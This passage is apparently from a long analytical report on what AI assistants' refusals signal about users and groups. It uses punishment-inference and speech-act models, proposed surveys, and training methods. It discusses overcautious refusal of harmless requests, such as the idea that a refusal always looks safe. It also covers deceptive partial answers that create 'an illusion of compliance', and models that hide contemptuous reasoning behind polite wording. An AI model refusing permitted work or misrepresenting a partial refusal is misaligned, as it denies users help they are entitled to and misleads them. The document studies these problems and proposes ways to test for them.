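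Radkani and colleagues fitted their model to the first study, then used it unchanged to predict how beliefs would shift in the other two. They compared it with simpler models that included only the harm to the target, or only that harm and the consequences for the authority. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual changes in belief.

| Belief | Full model | Better of the simpler models |
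|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the act | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Authority's concern for justice | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Authority's bias | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Authority's selfishness | 0.65 | 0.49 |

This strongly supports the idea that people judge the act and the authority together. The model doesn't account for some things, such as a general tendency to think that unjust authorities are also selfish. The participants were all English-speaking adults in the United States, reading about strangers in fictional places. People may react differently to an authority they deal with every day.

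### One punishment, opposite conclusions

In a fourth study, 165 people read that on each of four consecutive days, an authority had harshly punished somebody for daxing. Some had learned beforehand that daxing was harmful. Others knew nothing about daxing but believed that the authority was just. By the fourth day, both groups believed that daxing was wrong and that the authority was just.

The remaining participants had learned that daxing was harmless. After the same four punishments, they were still 2.0 points away from the people who had learned that it was harmful. Neither group had started with information about the authority's motives, but the punishments also led them to differ by about 1.7 points on how much the authority cared about justice.

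The model predicts this split even if everyone reasons perfectly. Here, people had the same evidence and differed only in their starting beliefs. In MIT's article about the research, *Learning from punishment* (2025), Saxe says people often assume that anyone who disagrees with them must have different evidence or be crazy.

Refusals could divide people in the same way. If an assistant repeatedly refuses to write jokes about religion, people who consider such jokes cruel may see the refusals as proof that the company has good values, while people who consider the jokes harmless may decide that the company is biased or cowardly. Further refusals would only strengthen the second group's view. A company that wants to teach that group to respect religion would probably fail, though the study gives no reason to expect refusals to make the jokes seem more acceptable, since the punishments never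 led people to think that daxing was morally right.

### How refusing differs from punishing

A refusal withholds something a person hasn't received yet, usually to prevent a future harm, whereas a punishment takes something away because of what the person has done. A refusal can therefore be fair even if the asker has done nothing wrong, as when an assistant won't explain nerve gas to a chemistry teacher. A model of refusals would have to compare the asker's loss with the danger of answering, rather than a penalty with the wrongness of an act.

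A study of refusals would also need separate measures of bias toward the asker and toward the group named in the request. Punishment in these experiments has one target, but a refused joke involves both. An assistant might be protective of the group and suspicious of the asker, or well disposed to the asker and squeamish about the group, and a single measure of bias would hide the difference.

Observers also have to work out who made the decision, because an assistant's refusal may come from any of four sources, whereas Paji alone decides what happens to Tudo's jats.

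The authority's own interests are more complicated too. In Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2022), in *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action*, the punisher also cares about what an audience will think:

*U*′(*p*) = *U*(*p*) + *rR*(*p*)

Here *R*(*p*) is the probability that the response creates the impression the punisher wants, and *r* is how much the punisher values that impression. The model reproduces an odd finding from earlier experiments, in which people became less willing to punish an unfair player when offered a small payment for it. Presumably they didn't want to look greedy. Companies also care about their image, and a refusal can protect them from an embarrassing screenshot. Users who suspect this motive have reason to treat the refusal as weaker evidence of concern for others.

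A refusal consists largely of words, and it may include a reprimand. Radkani and colleagues left reprimands to future work, but a reprimand may work like a punishment even when it does the target no material harm. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (2021), Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect harmless punishments to be as effective as harmful ones if they communicate a message. On that view, "you should be ashamed of asking" is closer to punishment than "I can't help with that".

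### Models of what words convey

Researchers have built similar models for language, known as rational speech act models. They turn Grice's reasoning into probabilities. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, describe three imaginary participants. A literal listener considers every meaning *m* that makes an utterance *u* true. A speaker chooses words by predicting what that listener will understand. A pragmatic listener then works out which meaning would have led the speaker to choose those words:

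- Literal listener: P₀(*m* | *u*) ∝ P(*m*) × truth of *u* given *m*
- Speaker: P₁(*u* | *m*) ∝ exp(*a*[log P₀(*m* | *u*) − cost of *u*])
- Pragmatic listener: P₂(*m* | *u*) ∝ P(*m*) × P₁(*u* | *m*)

The constant *a* plays the same role as *β* in the punishment model. Suppose a speaker has to pick out one of three objects, a blue square, a blue circle or a green square, with a single word. A literal listener who hears "blue" gives each blue object a probability of 0.5. If *a* is 1 and all words take equal effort, a speaker who means the circle says "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third of the time, while a speaker who means the blue square says "blue" half the time. A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" takes these rates into account and gives the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the circle 0.4.

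Strong expectations can reverse this result. If the listener already thinks the speaker probably means the circle, they may still guess the circle after hearing "blue". A user who expects assistants to be prudish about religion could likewise read prudishness into a refusal that another user finds neutral.

For refusals, the possible meanings would be reasons for refusing, and the utterances would include a bare refusal, an explanation and an offer of another joke. Researchers would also need a list of what else the assistant could have said. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to propose and score the alternatives and a probabilistic model for the inference. Across six experiments with 1,554 people, the combination captured how people interpret everyday actions. For example, two people biting into the same burrito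 usually suggests a close relationship, but less so if the food truck has only one burrito left.

The same technique could generate replies an assistant might plausibly have given to a joke request. Researchers would still need to check that real users think of those alternatives.

### A refused joke in numbers

In a hypothetical example of how a reader might update on a refusal, a user asks for a joke about a religious group and the assistant refuses. The reader considers three explanations. The assistant may be applying a rule that weighs harm to every group equally, treating this group as taboo, or suspecting the user of bad motives.

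| Explanation | Belief at first | Chance of this refusal | Belief after the refusal | Chance of writing the other joke | Belief after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed harm rule | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Taboo on the group | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.9 | 0.43 |
| Suspicion of the asker | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.23 | 0.3 | 0.13 |

To update after the refusal, the reader multiplies the initial probability of each explanation by the chance that it would produce a refusal. This gives 0.30, 0.16 and 0.14, which add up to 0.60. Dividing each by 0.60 gives the updated probabilities. The harm rule becomes somewhat less likely but is still by far the most likely explanation.

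Then the same user asks for the same joke about another group, and the assistant writes it. Repeating the calculation makes the taboo and the harm rule almost equally likely. (The last column adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.) Suspicion becomes less likely, because an assistant that distrusted the user would probably have refused both jokes. The comparison changes the reader's estimates much more than the refusal did.

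The result depends heavily on the generous assumption that an even-handed rule had a 0.5 chance of allowing the second joke after forbidding the first. That could be reasonable if the first group faces much more violence. But if the joke is equally risky for both groups, an even-handed assistant should treat both groups alike except by chance. Lowering that chance from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the final belief in a taboo to 0.67 and cuts belief in the harm rule to 0.14.

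A second reader, who belongs to the named group and has met this kind of awkwardness before, starts with probabilities of 0.2 for the harm rule, 0.6 for the taboo and 0.2 for suspicion. Given the chances in the table, this reader's belief in the taboo rises to 0.82. The two readers' beliefs in the taboo were 0.40 apart before the refusal and are still 0.40 apart, although both have risen. If we asked the readers only at the end, the refusal would seem to have caused their whole disagreement.

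### A study of readers

Researchers could test these inferences with contrast pairs. Participants might read that someone preparing a wedding speech asked an AI assistant for a gentle joke about one religion, and the assistant refused. Half the participants would then see the same assistant write the same joke about a second religion, and the rest would see nothing more.

The study would need members of both religions and people who belong to neither. Members of the named group can report whether they feel protected or shut out, and members of the other group can report whether they mind being the acceptable target. People who belong to neither stand in for onlookers who see refusals as screenshots. Some participants in each group should imagine that they made the request, since an accusation may feel different to the person who receives it.

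Half the participants would believe that an AI assistant wrote the replies, and half that an employee of a speechwriting service did, but the wording must be the same for both groups. Earlier experiments suggest that people read less into a machine's choice of words than a person's, but those experiments didn't involve refusals. If participants feel less insulted when they think the AI wrote the refusal, but are just as convinced that the service treats the religions unequally, they are probably treating the refusal as evidence of the service's rules rather than as a personal message.

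Another condition would try to cancel the implied criticism by adding, "I don't mean to suggest anything bad about you or about this religion." If the insult came from an implicature, this should remove much of it. The denial should help less with participants who have seen the contrasting joke, because it can't cancel evidence of unequal treatment. The denial might also increase the insult by raising a criticism that some participants hadn't thought of.

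Participants would divide 100 votes among possible explanations, including the three in the worked example, a technical mistake and "something else", both before and after seeing the reply. Radkani and Saxe used 100 votes in a pilot with 30 people because the spread of votes shows how certain a person is, which a single rating can't show. Asking beforehand could suggest explanations that people wouldn't have thought of themselves, so some participants should answer only after seeing the reply.

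Participants would also rate the refusal on three separate scales:

| Scale | Sample statement |
|---|---|
| Disrespect | "The reply treated someone as less worthy of respect than other people." |
| Suspicion | "The reply treated the person asking as someone who might cause harm." |
| Annoyance | "It was annoying not to get the joke." |

The disrespect scale should appear twice, once about the asker and once about the religion. Disrespect and suspicion often occur together, but airport security can suspect a traveller politely, and a doctor can patronize a patient without suspecting them of anything. The users Tang and colleagues interviewed described both disrespect and suspicion.

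To separate annoyance from perceived disrespect, the study needs a refusal that readers couldn't plausibly take as an insult, such as a message that the service is down. If a moral refusal scores no higher than this on disrespect, readers who dislike it are probably just annoyed. The wording should otherwise stay fixed, as in Nahar and colleagues' study, which used a standard sentence for refusals. But one sentence can't represent every assistant, so researchers should repeat the study with several refusals from current models.

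Two speakers, two contrast conditions, two cancellation conditions and three kinds of reader make 24 combinations. With 50 people in each, the study would need 1,200 participants, about as many as the first three punishment studies had. Adding the service-failure message and the participants who answer only at the end would increase that number. The study could also include a run of four refusals to test whether initial differences between groups persist.

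Radkani and colleagues used imaginary societies so that they could control what people believed beforehand. Here researchers would have to use real religions, because a group's history affects whether a refusal hurts or reassures people. They would lose some control over starting beliefs, so they would need to measure them carefully. A smaller version with invented groups could show whether the basic pattern appears without that history.

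### Language models in place of readers

Recruiting 1,200 people is slow and expensive, so researchers may be tempted to ask a language model how insulting each refusal is. Whether that works depends on the task. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, devised a test that takes three human ratings of each item, replaces one with a model's rating and checks how well the ratings still agree. With *R* for agreement, the model passes if the data show with enough statistical confidence that

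*R*(mixed) + 0.1 × [1 − *R*(human)] > *R*(human)

The second term allows the mixed panel's agreement to be slightly lower than the humans', because a model costs less than a person. For example, if the humans' agreement is 0.20, the mixed panel's has to be above 0.12.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 collections of text, images, audio and video. Under the study's standard instructions, models passed in 71 of 201 model-collection pairings. Every model tested on restaurant reviews passed, but none passed on hate speech or persuasion. Those failures matter here because a model used to assess refusals would need similar social judgment.

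A model can also pass overall but fail for a particular group of people. On a collection of conversations rated for safety, four models passed with their best instructions when the researchers pooled all the human raters. When the researchers tested each of 13 demographic groups separately, three of the four failed for Latinx raters. A company that used one of those three to check its refusals could miss how Latinx users interpret them.

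Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group doesn't reliably fix this. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) compared 23 models' ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness with human ratings. Without demographic instructions, the models came closest to the judgments of white, college-educated raters. Telling them to take a minority group's viewpoint tended to move them further from that group's judgments, most strongly on offensiveness.

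One Reddit comment in the collection was a complaint about politicians who tell women what to do with their bodies. Of four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. When asked to answer as a woman, a large Llama model gave an 84% probability to "not offensive at all" and almost none to the top two ratings. Its probabilities mostly reflected a single view, although the women disagreed. Four raters are too few to establish what women in general think, but the overall pattern held across thousands of texts.

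Averages can hide such disagreements even when the raters are human. Four men also rated the comment, and their answers clustered around the middle, yet their average was the same as the women's. A study of refusals should therefore report the full spread of answers for each group. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) makes a related criticism of model judges, which tend to agree with one another more than people do. This agreement can look like quality, but it may mean that the judges have lost useful disagreement about a contested idea such as hate speech.

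The judge of refusals is usually a model that its developer has trained to refuse, so it may rate a stern refusal as simply correct behaviour. It may also refuse to judge a reply, as Li and colleagues' judge did for 0.5% of replies. Models are still useful for suggesting alternative replies and for sorting thousands of refusals by wording. People should decide what a sample of each kind conveys, and researchers should check any automated judge against the judgments of each group of readers.

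### What a survey can't settle

Even a perfect survey would measure only what people think a refusal means. Under Anderson and Pildes's theory of public meaning, everyone can be wrong about that, as many Americans once were about what it meant to compliment female colleagues on their looks. If 90% of users saw nothing wrong with an assistant that treated gay relationships as indecent, the 10% who objected could still be right.

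This objection rules out settling public meaning by majority vote, but surveys can still be useful. The theory requires that a community be able to recognize an act's meaning on reflection, and a study can give people the chance to reflect. After collecting first answers, researchers could tell participants about the four possible sources of a refusal and show them the results of many contrast pairs. They could then have participants from different groups discuss this information, and ask again. A reading that participants still hold afterward is better evidence of public meaning than a first impression. If most people drop an accusation once they learn that a filter misfired, the accusation was probably a mistake.

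The Bayesian model also explains how two readers can respond sensibly to the same refusal and still reach different conclusions, because they started with different beliefs. To settle their disagreement, we have to ask which starting beliefs were reasonable. A gay teenager who has often seen adults treat his relationships as indecent has good grounds to suspect an assistant of doing the same. A classmate who has never seen this happen has an excuse for not suspecting it, but less of one after hearing what the teenager has been through.

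Researchers can check some starting beliefs against the facts, such as how often an assistant refuses harmless questions about gay relationships. Other disagreements are about values. Two people might agree on what caused a refusal and still disagree about whether protecting a group from jokes is respectful or condescending. A survey can show how many people hold each view and whether members of the group tend to share it, but deciding who is right requires moral argument.

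## Whether training on harm alone can avoid stigmatizing signals

A developer might hope to stay out of these moral arguments by giving its assistant no views about groups. Harm-only training seems like a way to do this, if harm to everyone counts equally.

### The case for refusing on harm alone

Expressive theory offers some support for training on harm alone. Anderson and Pildes hold that the attitude behind an act depends on what the agent counted as a reason for it. An assistant that applied the harm rule perfectly would refuse only because the answer would probably hurt someone, never because it found the subject distasteful or its developer feared embarrassment. Nobody could fairly complain that the assistant ranked them below other people by refusing.

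This rule gives good results in the three invented cases. The gay teenager's question about his classmate endangers nobody, so the assistant gives him advice. It refuses to argue that a religious minority is subhuman, because such essays contribute to people getting hurt. It tells the joke about both religions or about neither, unless one joke is more dangerous.

Training an assistant to send good messages also has risks. An assistant trained to show esteem for minorities might open a recipe for challah with a paragraph on the achievements of the Jewish people, which would have the same effect as the signs welcoming Jews to public toilets. Anderson and Pildes warn against this kind of mistake, pointing out that a benevolent person aims at what is good for others and not at being benevolent. They conclude that if we look after people's other interests on the right principles, "people's expressive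 interests will take care of themselves".

But they require that we look after those interests "in the right way", for instance respectfully and considerately. Good intentions aren't enough, since a visitor who doesn't know the local customs can show disrespect by failing to shake someone's hand. Harm-only training sets no standard for manners, so it doesn't meet this requirement as it stands. The model it produces also learns to estimate harm from imperfect examples.

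### Overestimating harm for one group

A model learns to estimate harm by training on cases that people or other models have judged. If those judges rated otherwise similar requests as more harmful when they mentioned Muslims, the model will probably learn to do the same.

Suppose a model scores the expected harm of each request from 0 to 1 and refuses anything above 0.5. A thousand requests mention a particular group, and their true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. An accurate model refuses 500 of them. A model that overestimates harm by 0.1 for this group refuses the 600 with true scores above 0.4, including 100 it would have answered if they had mentioned anyone else.

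Real requests are mostly harmless, so the effect would usually be smaller. If 900 of the thousand had true scores near zero and only the other 100 were spread evenly, the same error would raise the number of refusals from 50 to 60. Few users would notice, but all ten extra refusals would fall on borderline requests, such as teasing jokes and awkward questions, where people are most likely to wonder what the assistant thinks of them.

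Errors can do damage even when they average out to zero. A model that knows little about a small religion may overestimate the harm of some requests about it and underestimate the harm of others. Suppose 900 such requests have a true harm score of 0.3, and the model scores a tenth of them 0.3 too high and another tenth 0.3 too low. It wrongly refuses the 90 requests it scored too high. The underestimates don't make up for this, because the model would have answered those requests anyway.

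A bad estimate of harm can arguably express an attitude, though a defender of harm-only training could call it just a factual mistake. In an example from Anderson and Pildes, a book reviewer can't imagine that a certain novelist is capable of sophistication, so she interprets his words in ways that make him look simple-minded. She doesn't know that she feels contempt for him, and presumably thinks she is only describing the book. A model might likewise associate a question about sending money to relatives with birthdays if the relatives live in Canada, and with terrorism if they live in Pakistan. Its rule about harm would be even-handed, but its estimates would still express suspicion of Pakistanis.

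Contrast pairs offer a way to correct the estimates. The developer takes a request, changes only the group, and has the model score both versions. Training then adds a penalty for any difference between the two scores, *H*₁ and *H*₂:

penalty = *k*(*H*₁ − *H*₂)²

The constant *k* sets how much unequal treatment counts relative to the model's other errors. If the scores are 0.55 and 0.45, the penalty is 0.01*k*, and bringing the scores closer together reduces it.

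The penalty disappears whether the scores meet at 0.45 or at 0.55. If they meet at 0.55, the assistant refuses both requests, much as Jackson treated everyone alike by closing its swimming pools. So the developer also has to check how many harmless requests the assistant refuses.

Covering every group takes a lot of work. Khorramrouz and Levy used 41 groups, and comparing each only with others of the same kind takes 275 pairs for a single request, before adding combinations such as "Mexican men". Pairs written in English may not help Chinese speakers, since Im and colleagues found that the pattern of false refusals changed with the language. Swapping group names also won't correct a model that reacts to subtler signs, such as a surname or a neighbourhood.

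A more serious problem is that the same claim can be more harmful about one group than another, as with the claim that a group secretly controls the banks. If training forces the scores for Jews and Canadians to match, the assistant has to either refuse a strange remark about Canadians or write a conspiracy theory about Jews. Somebody must decide for each pair whether the difference is legitimate, which is the kind of moral judgment the developer had hoped to avoid.

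### Accurate refusals at unequal rates

Now suppose the estimates are perfect. Suppose also that 200 out of a thousand requests mentioning Jews ask for antisemitic material, while 20 out of a thousand mentioning Canadians ask for something hateful. An assistant that refuses only the hateful requests will refuse 20% of those about Jews and 2% of those about Canadians, because people ask for hateful material about Jews more often. Contrast pairs won't reveal any bias, because the assistant treats matching requests alike.

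Someone who sees only the refusal rates could easily conclude that the assistant treats Jews as unmentionable. But the company can't make the rates match without making the assistant's decisions worse. To lower the rate for requests about Jews from 20% to 2%, the assistant would have to write 180 antisemitic pieces, and to raise the rate for requests about Canadians from 2% to 20%, it would have to refuse 180 harmless requests.

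Anderson and Pildes say that policies equally consistent with equal concern and respect can still have very different cultural effects, and that lawmakers should care about those effects too. So a group's reputation could suffer from refusals that express nothing bad about it.

Ambiguous requests raise a harder problem. A Jewish woman asks for jokes about Jewish mothers for her sister's wedding. If antisemites send that message more often than bigots ask for jokes about Canadian mothers, the expected harm of answering is higher. An assistant that treats its reply as a policy for 1,000 senders, as Anthropic suggests, might refuse her but help a Canadian woman who asks for jokes about Canadian mothers for her own sister's wedding. The assistant would have made no factual mistake, but the Jewish woman would go without her jokes because of how antisemites use them.

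A statistically accurate judgment can still be offensive. Perhaps most of the Black men who stood near that hotel entrance were valets. The guest still insulted the man he handed his keys to, because he relied on the man's race even though he could see the suit and briefcase. An assistant has a better excuse for relying on group statistics if the danger is grave and it has no other evidence. When the request is for a wedding joke, it could read the rest of the conversation or ask a question.

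OpenAI seems to be moving in this direction. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company's October revision of its rules includes a subsection on how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to judge what people intend. This would help the woman if the assistant remembered that she was Jewish. It could hurt someone whose history looked suspicious out of context, and it would not help a new user, who has no history.

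For onlookers, the obvious remedy is to explain refusals. If an assistant refuses to write that Jews started a war, it can explain that the claim is false and that people have used it to justify murder. A company could also publish what the refused requests asked for alongside its refusal rates. In the October 2025 version of its rules, OpenAI (2025) made a general commitment of this kind, promising ChatGPT users transparency about the important rules behind its models' behaviour and the reasons for them. OpenAI later presented openness about the rules as a matter of fairness, because people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does before they can challenge unfair treatment.

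Giving reasons for a refusal also has drawbacks. If the assistant refused her the wedding jokes because of base rates, an honest explanation would be that too many of the people who ask for them are antisemites, which would offend her more than no explanation. A kinder explanation would be misleading, like some of the reasons given for the loan decisions. A bigot could also learn from a precise explanation which words to change in the request.

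### Equal scores for unequal wording

An assistant can make the right decision and still word it badly. If two refusals withhold the same information, training on harm alone doesn't favour one over the other, even if one is "I won't help with this one" and the other is "People like you shouldn't be asking for this."

A developer that trained only against harm would end up with a model that refused everything, so it also needs a score for helpfulness. One simple way to combine them is to multiply:

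reward = helpfulness × safety

If both refusals score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, both receive a reward of 0.1. Training pushes a model towards higher-reward replies, so a tie doesn't favor the respectful one. The model will keep whatever phrasing it picked up elsewhere.

Exact ties are probably rare in practice. The reward often comes from a reward model, which learns from people's preferences to score replies and may favour one style of refusal without anyone intending it. Zheng and colleagues tested this with five widely used reward models and with GPT-4o as a judge. The six systems scored five kinds of reply to 45 questions that sounded neutral and 440 that sounded harmful: a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, an offer of something related, a partial answer and a full answer. They scored the replies with no information about the user's motive, with an innocent motive and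 with a malicious one.

When the neutral-sounding questions came with a malicious motive, most of the systems switched from favouring full and partial answers to favouring flat refusals and refusals with a reason. Across both sets of questions, the partial answer was often the lowest-scoring way to refuse, though the people in the same study had liked it best. The systems' rankings also differed, and two systems ranked the full answer first on the harmful-sounding questions whatever the motive.

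Training on scores like these would push an assistant away from the refusals that people mind least. This may help explain why the nine language models in the study seldom gave partial answers. But none of the replies was meant to be insulting, so the results don't show whether a reward model would score a respectful refusal higher than a contemptuous one.

The partial answer is also an imperfect model of respect, because Zheng and colleagues designed it to be vague or incomplete without admitting that it was a refusal. They describe this as creating "an illusion of compliance". Some participants may have liked it because they didn't realize the assistant had refused them.

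A defender of harm-only training could count insult as another harm. Suppose shaming refusals cause 10,000 people 0.001 units of distress each and deter one crime that would have done 20 units of harm. The distress adds up to 10 units, so shaming everyone reduces total harm. Anderson and Pildes would reject this calculation because they deny that the two kinds of harm belong on one scale. Other people might accept it if the crime were serious enough. Either way, the developer would have to measure and weigh what its refusals convey, so it would no longer be training on harm alone in the sense defined here.

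### Safe completion

OpenAI's "safe completion" avoids part of this difficulty. Traditional refusal training teaches a model to decide which requests it should answer. When a request is ambiguous, the model often has to guess the user's motive. Safe completion instead teaches the model to focus on its reply and look for the most useful answer that would be safe to give anyone.

Suppose a user asks how burglars get past a certain kind of alarm. With invented scores, the same formula gives:

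| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions for disabling the alarm | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Common weaknesses of alarms and how to fix them | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The general answer scores much better. A worried homeowner and a burglar would both get it, so it doesn't imply that the user is a criminal. The developer has therefore made the assistant more respectful without measuring respect.

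The homeowner may still need a detail that the assistant left out. The method also doesn't remove every insult, since the assistant could begin its answer with "Burglary is wrong" and earn the same scores. And some requests have no useful safe version. If a user asks for an essay calling a minority subhuman, the assistant could offer to explain how propaganda works, but it can't write even part of the essay.

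Safe completion can also conflict with honesty if the assistant doesn't mention what it left out. In its constitution, Anthropic tells Claude not to give a watered-down answer while pretending to do its best, though Claude doesn't always have to explain why it is holding back. An assistant could satisfy both companies by adding, "I've left out the steps for disabling it." Users might then like the answer less because they would know it was a partial refusal.

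### What a narrow rule can teach

Training a model to refuse in certain cases may also change how it behaves in others. Anthropic's constitution gives the example of a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional topic, even when this isn't in the person's interest. Training on this rule might also teach Claude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about "covering myself" than about the person it is talking to, and Claude might then act that way elsewhere.

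When the man mentioned that alcohol made him tired, the assistant told him to see a doctor, and he felt that it was no longer on his side. If Anthropic is right, such an impression could accurately describe what a model has learned.

Harm-only training seems especially exposed to this risk. Its formula includes the harm that an answer might do but not the harm of withholding one, so a refusal always looks safe. OpenAI's October 2025 rules contained a limited version of the same assumption. OpenAI wrote that the model should default to inaction when two of the highest-ranking principles conflict. This is sensible when acting might cause a catastrophe. But a model that applied the same default to everyday questions would refuse whenever it was in doubt and leave the user to deal with the consequences.

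Anthropic presents the problem as a risk, and its example is about advice, not refusals. Researchers could test it by training two copies of a model to refuse the same requests, one with a bare rule and the other with an explanation of whom the rule protects. They could then give both an unrelated task, such as fixing a program, and compare how often each admits its own mistakes. A model that had learned to avoid blame should admit fewer.

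Anthropic's remedy is to explain its rules and rely more on judgment. *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the constitution, stresses that the document sets out the company's intentions and the reasons behind them. But judgment is less predictable than specific rules. OpenAI argued in March 2026 that specific rules reduce variation across similar prompts. It added that if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have no way to debate what a model should refuse. Contrast pairs are meant to detect variation across similar prompts, so a developer that relies on judgment has more reason to keep testing for it.

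### What the companies' rules require

OpenAI has since moved somewhat closer to Anthropic's approach. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, describes rules organized around five values, which should help models use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Harm minimization is only one of these values, alongside faithfulness to human intent, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America explains care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms.

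Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the revision also drops most of the rules on style. As quoted in *SpecEval*, an earlier version included the rule that a refusal should usually be one sentence, with a brief apology and statement that the assistant can't comply, and should never be preachy.

*SpecEval* found that GPT models followed this rule fairly well and that most other models did badly. Many of Claude's refusals were long and included comments that could seem judgmental, though Claude's developer had never promised to follow OpenAI's rules. The rule prevented lectures by removing almost everything except the refusal itself.

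The two companies' rules overlap a good deal on the matters that bear most directly on stigma:

| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed bad intent | Treats needlessly assuming or mentioning bad intent as a failure, but lets Claude stay wary after a user says they want to hurt someone | Told models to "assume best intentions" in the version in force in March 2026; the October revision adds guidance on using context |
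| Moralizing | Tells Claude not to lecture people who haven't asked for ethical guidance | Banned preachy refusals in an earlier version; the October revision drops most style rules |
| Protected groups | Asks Claude to weigh equal treatment and the protection of vulnerable groups, and not to help businesses discriminate illegally against users | Had separate rules on fairness and on hateful content about protected groups in the version of February 2025 |

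The entry on OpenAI's protected groups comes from the rule headings Mowshowitz listed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The older entries are probably still a fair guide to what OpenAI wants. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October revision with its predecessor and judged the two similar in philosophy and in practice.

Both companies have treated a false accusation or an unwanted lecture as a fault, even when the assistant was right to refuse. They differ more on protected groups. A rule about hateful content gives users something definite to cite when an assistant mocks one religion and not another. Anthropic's approach leaves more room to consider a group's history, but equal treatment and the protection of vulnerable groups can conflict, and reasonable readers could weigh them differently.

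Written rules don't guarantee good refusals, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's replies might not always live up to the constitution. Examples may not help much either if they are too easy. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's rules have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An example about jokes for a Jewish wedding would teach a model more than one about antisemitic propaganda, which most models can already identify as something to refuse.

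### Respectful words and respectful decisions

A developer that wanted better wording could add a respect score to the reward. The model would soon learn to stop writing "People like you shouldn't be asking for this," but it is less clear that its attitude would have changed.

On Anderson and Pildes's theory, whether training on harm alone can avoid stigmatizing signals depends on what the model still counts as a reason to refuse. If an assistant refuses the gay teenager because it treats gay relationships as indecent, a warmer refusal leaves that principle in place, and he would still suffer an expressive harm, though a less painful one. Polite wording could even make the problem last longer, because a rude refusal gives people something to complain about, while he might accept a kind one and never learn that a straight classmate got advice.

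But courtesy that follows a rule can be sincere. The neighbourhood association was friendly to a resident whom all its members disliked, and it invited him to the block party rather than just politely declining his company. Similarly, a developer's respect for users can be sincere if the rule requiring it governs which requests the assistant answers as well as how it refuses the rest.

Researchers can test whether a model has learned to respect users or only to sound polite. Some of OpenAI's models reason in text before they reply, and OpenAI withholds this text from users partly because it may contain thoughts that break the rules. The company's researchers could check whether a model that writes "I can't help with this one" has just described the user in its reasoning as a probable bigot. This test would be much less useful if the company also rewarded the model for polite reasoning. In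 that case, researchers could look at tasks where the model isn't scored on courtesy, such as writing a note about the user for another program.

Respect is difficult to score. *SpecEval* describes model judges that marked replies as violations for explaining how to perform CPR. The rule was meant to prevent imminent harm, but it asked for generic advice, and the judges followed its wording over its purpose. A judge scoring refusals for respect might similarly reward an assistant for saying how much it respects the user.

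Using respect as a minimum standard would reduce this danger, and it fits Anderson and Pildes's view that good expression isn't something to maximize. A developer could reject any refusal that insults the user or the group but give no extra reward for warmth, so training wouldn't encourage the model to praise a user's curiosity before turning them down.

The developer should still correct the model's decisions about what to refuse before polishing the wording. If it runs contrast pairs while the model is blunt, an insulting refusal may help staff find the bad estimate of harm behind it. Once every refusal is equally polite, staff will have only the difference in refusal rates as evidence.
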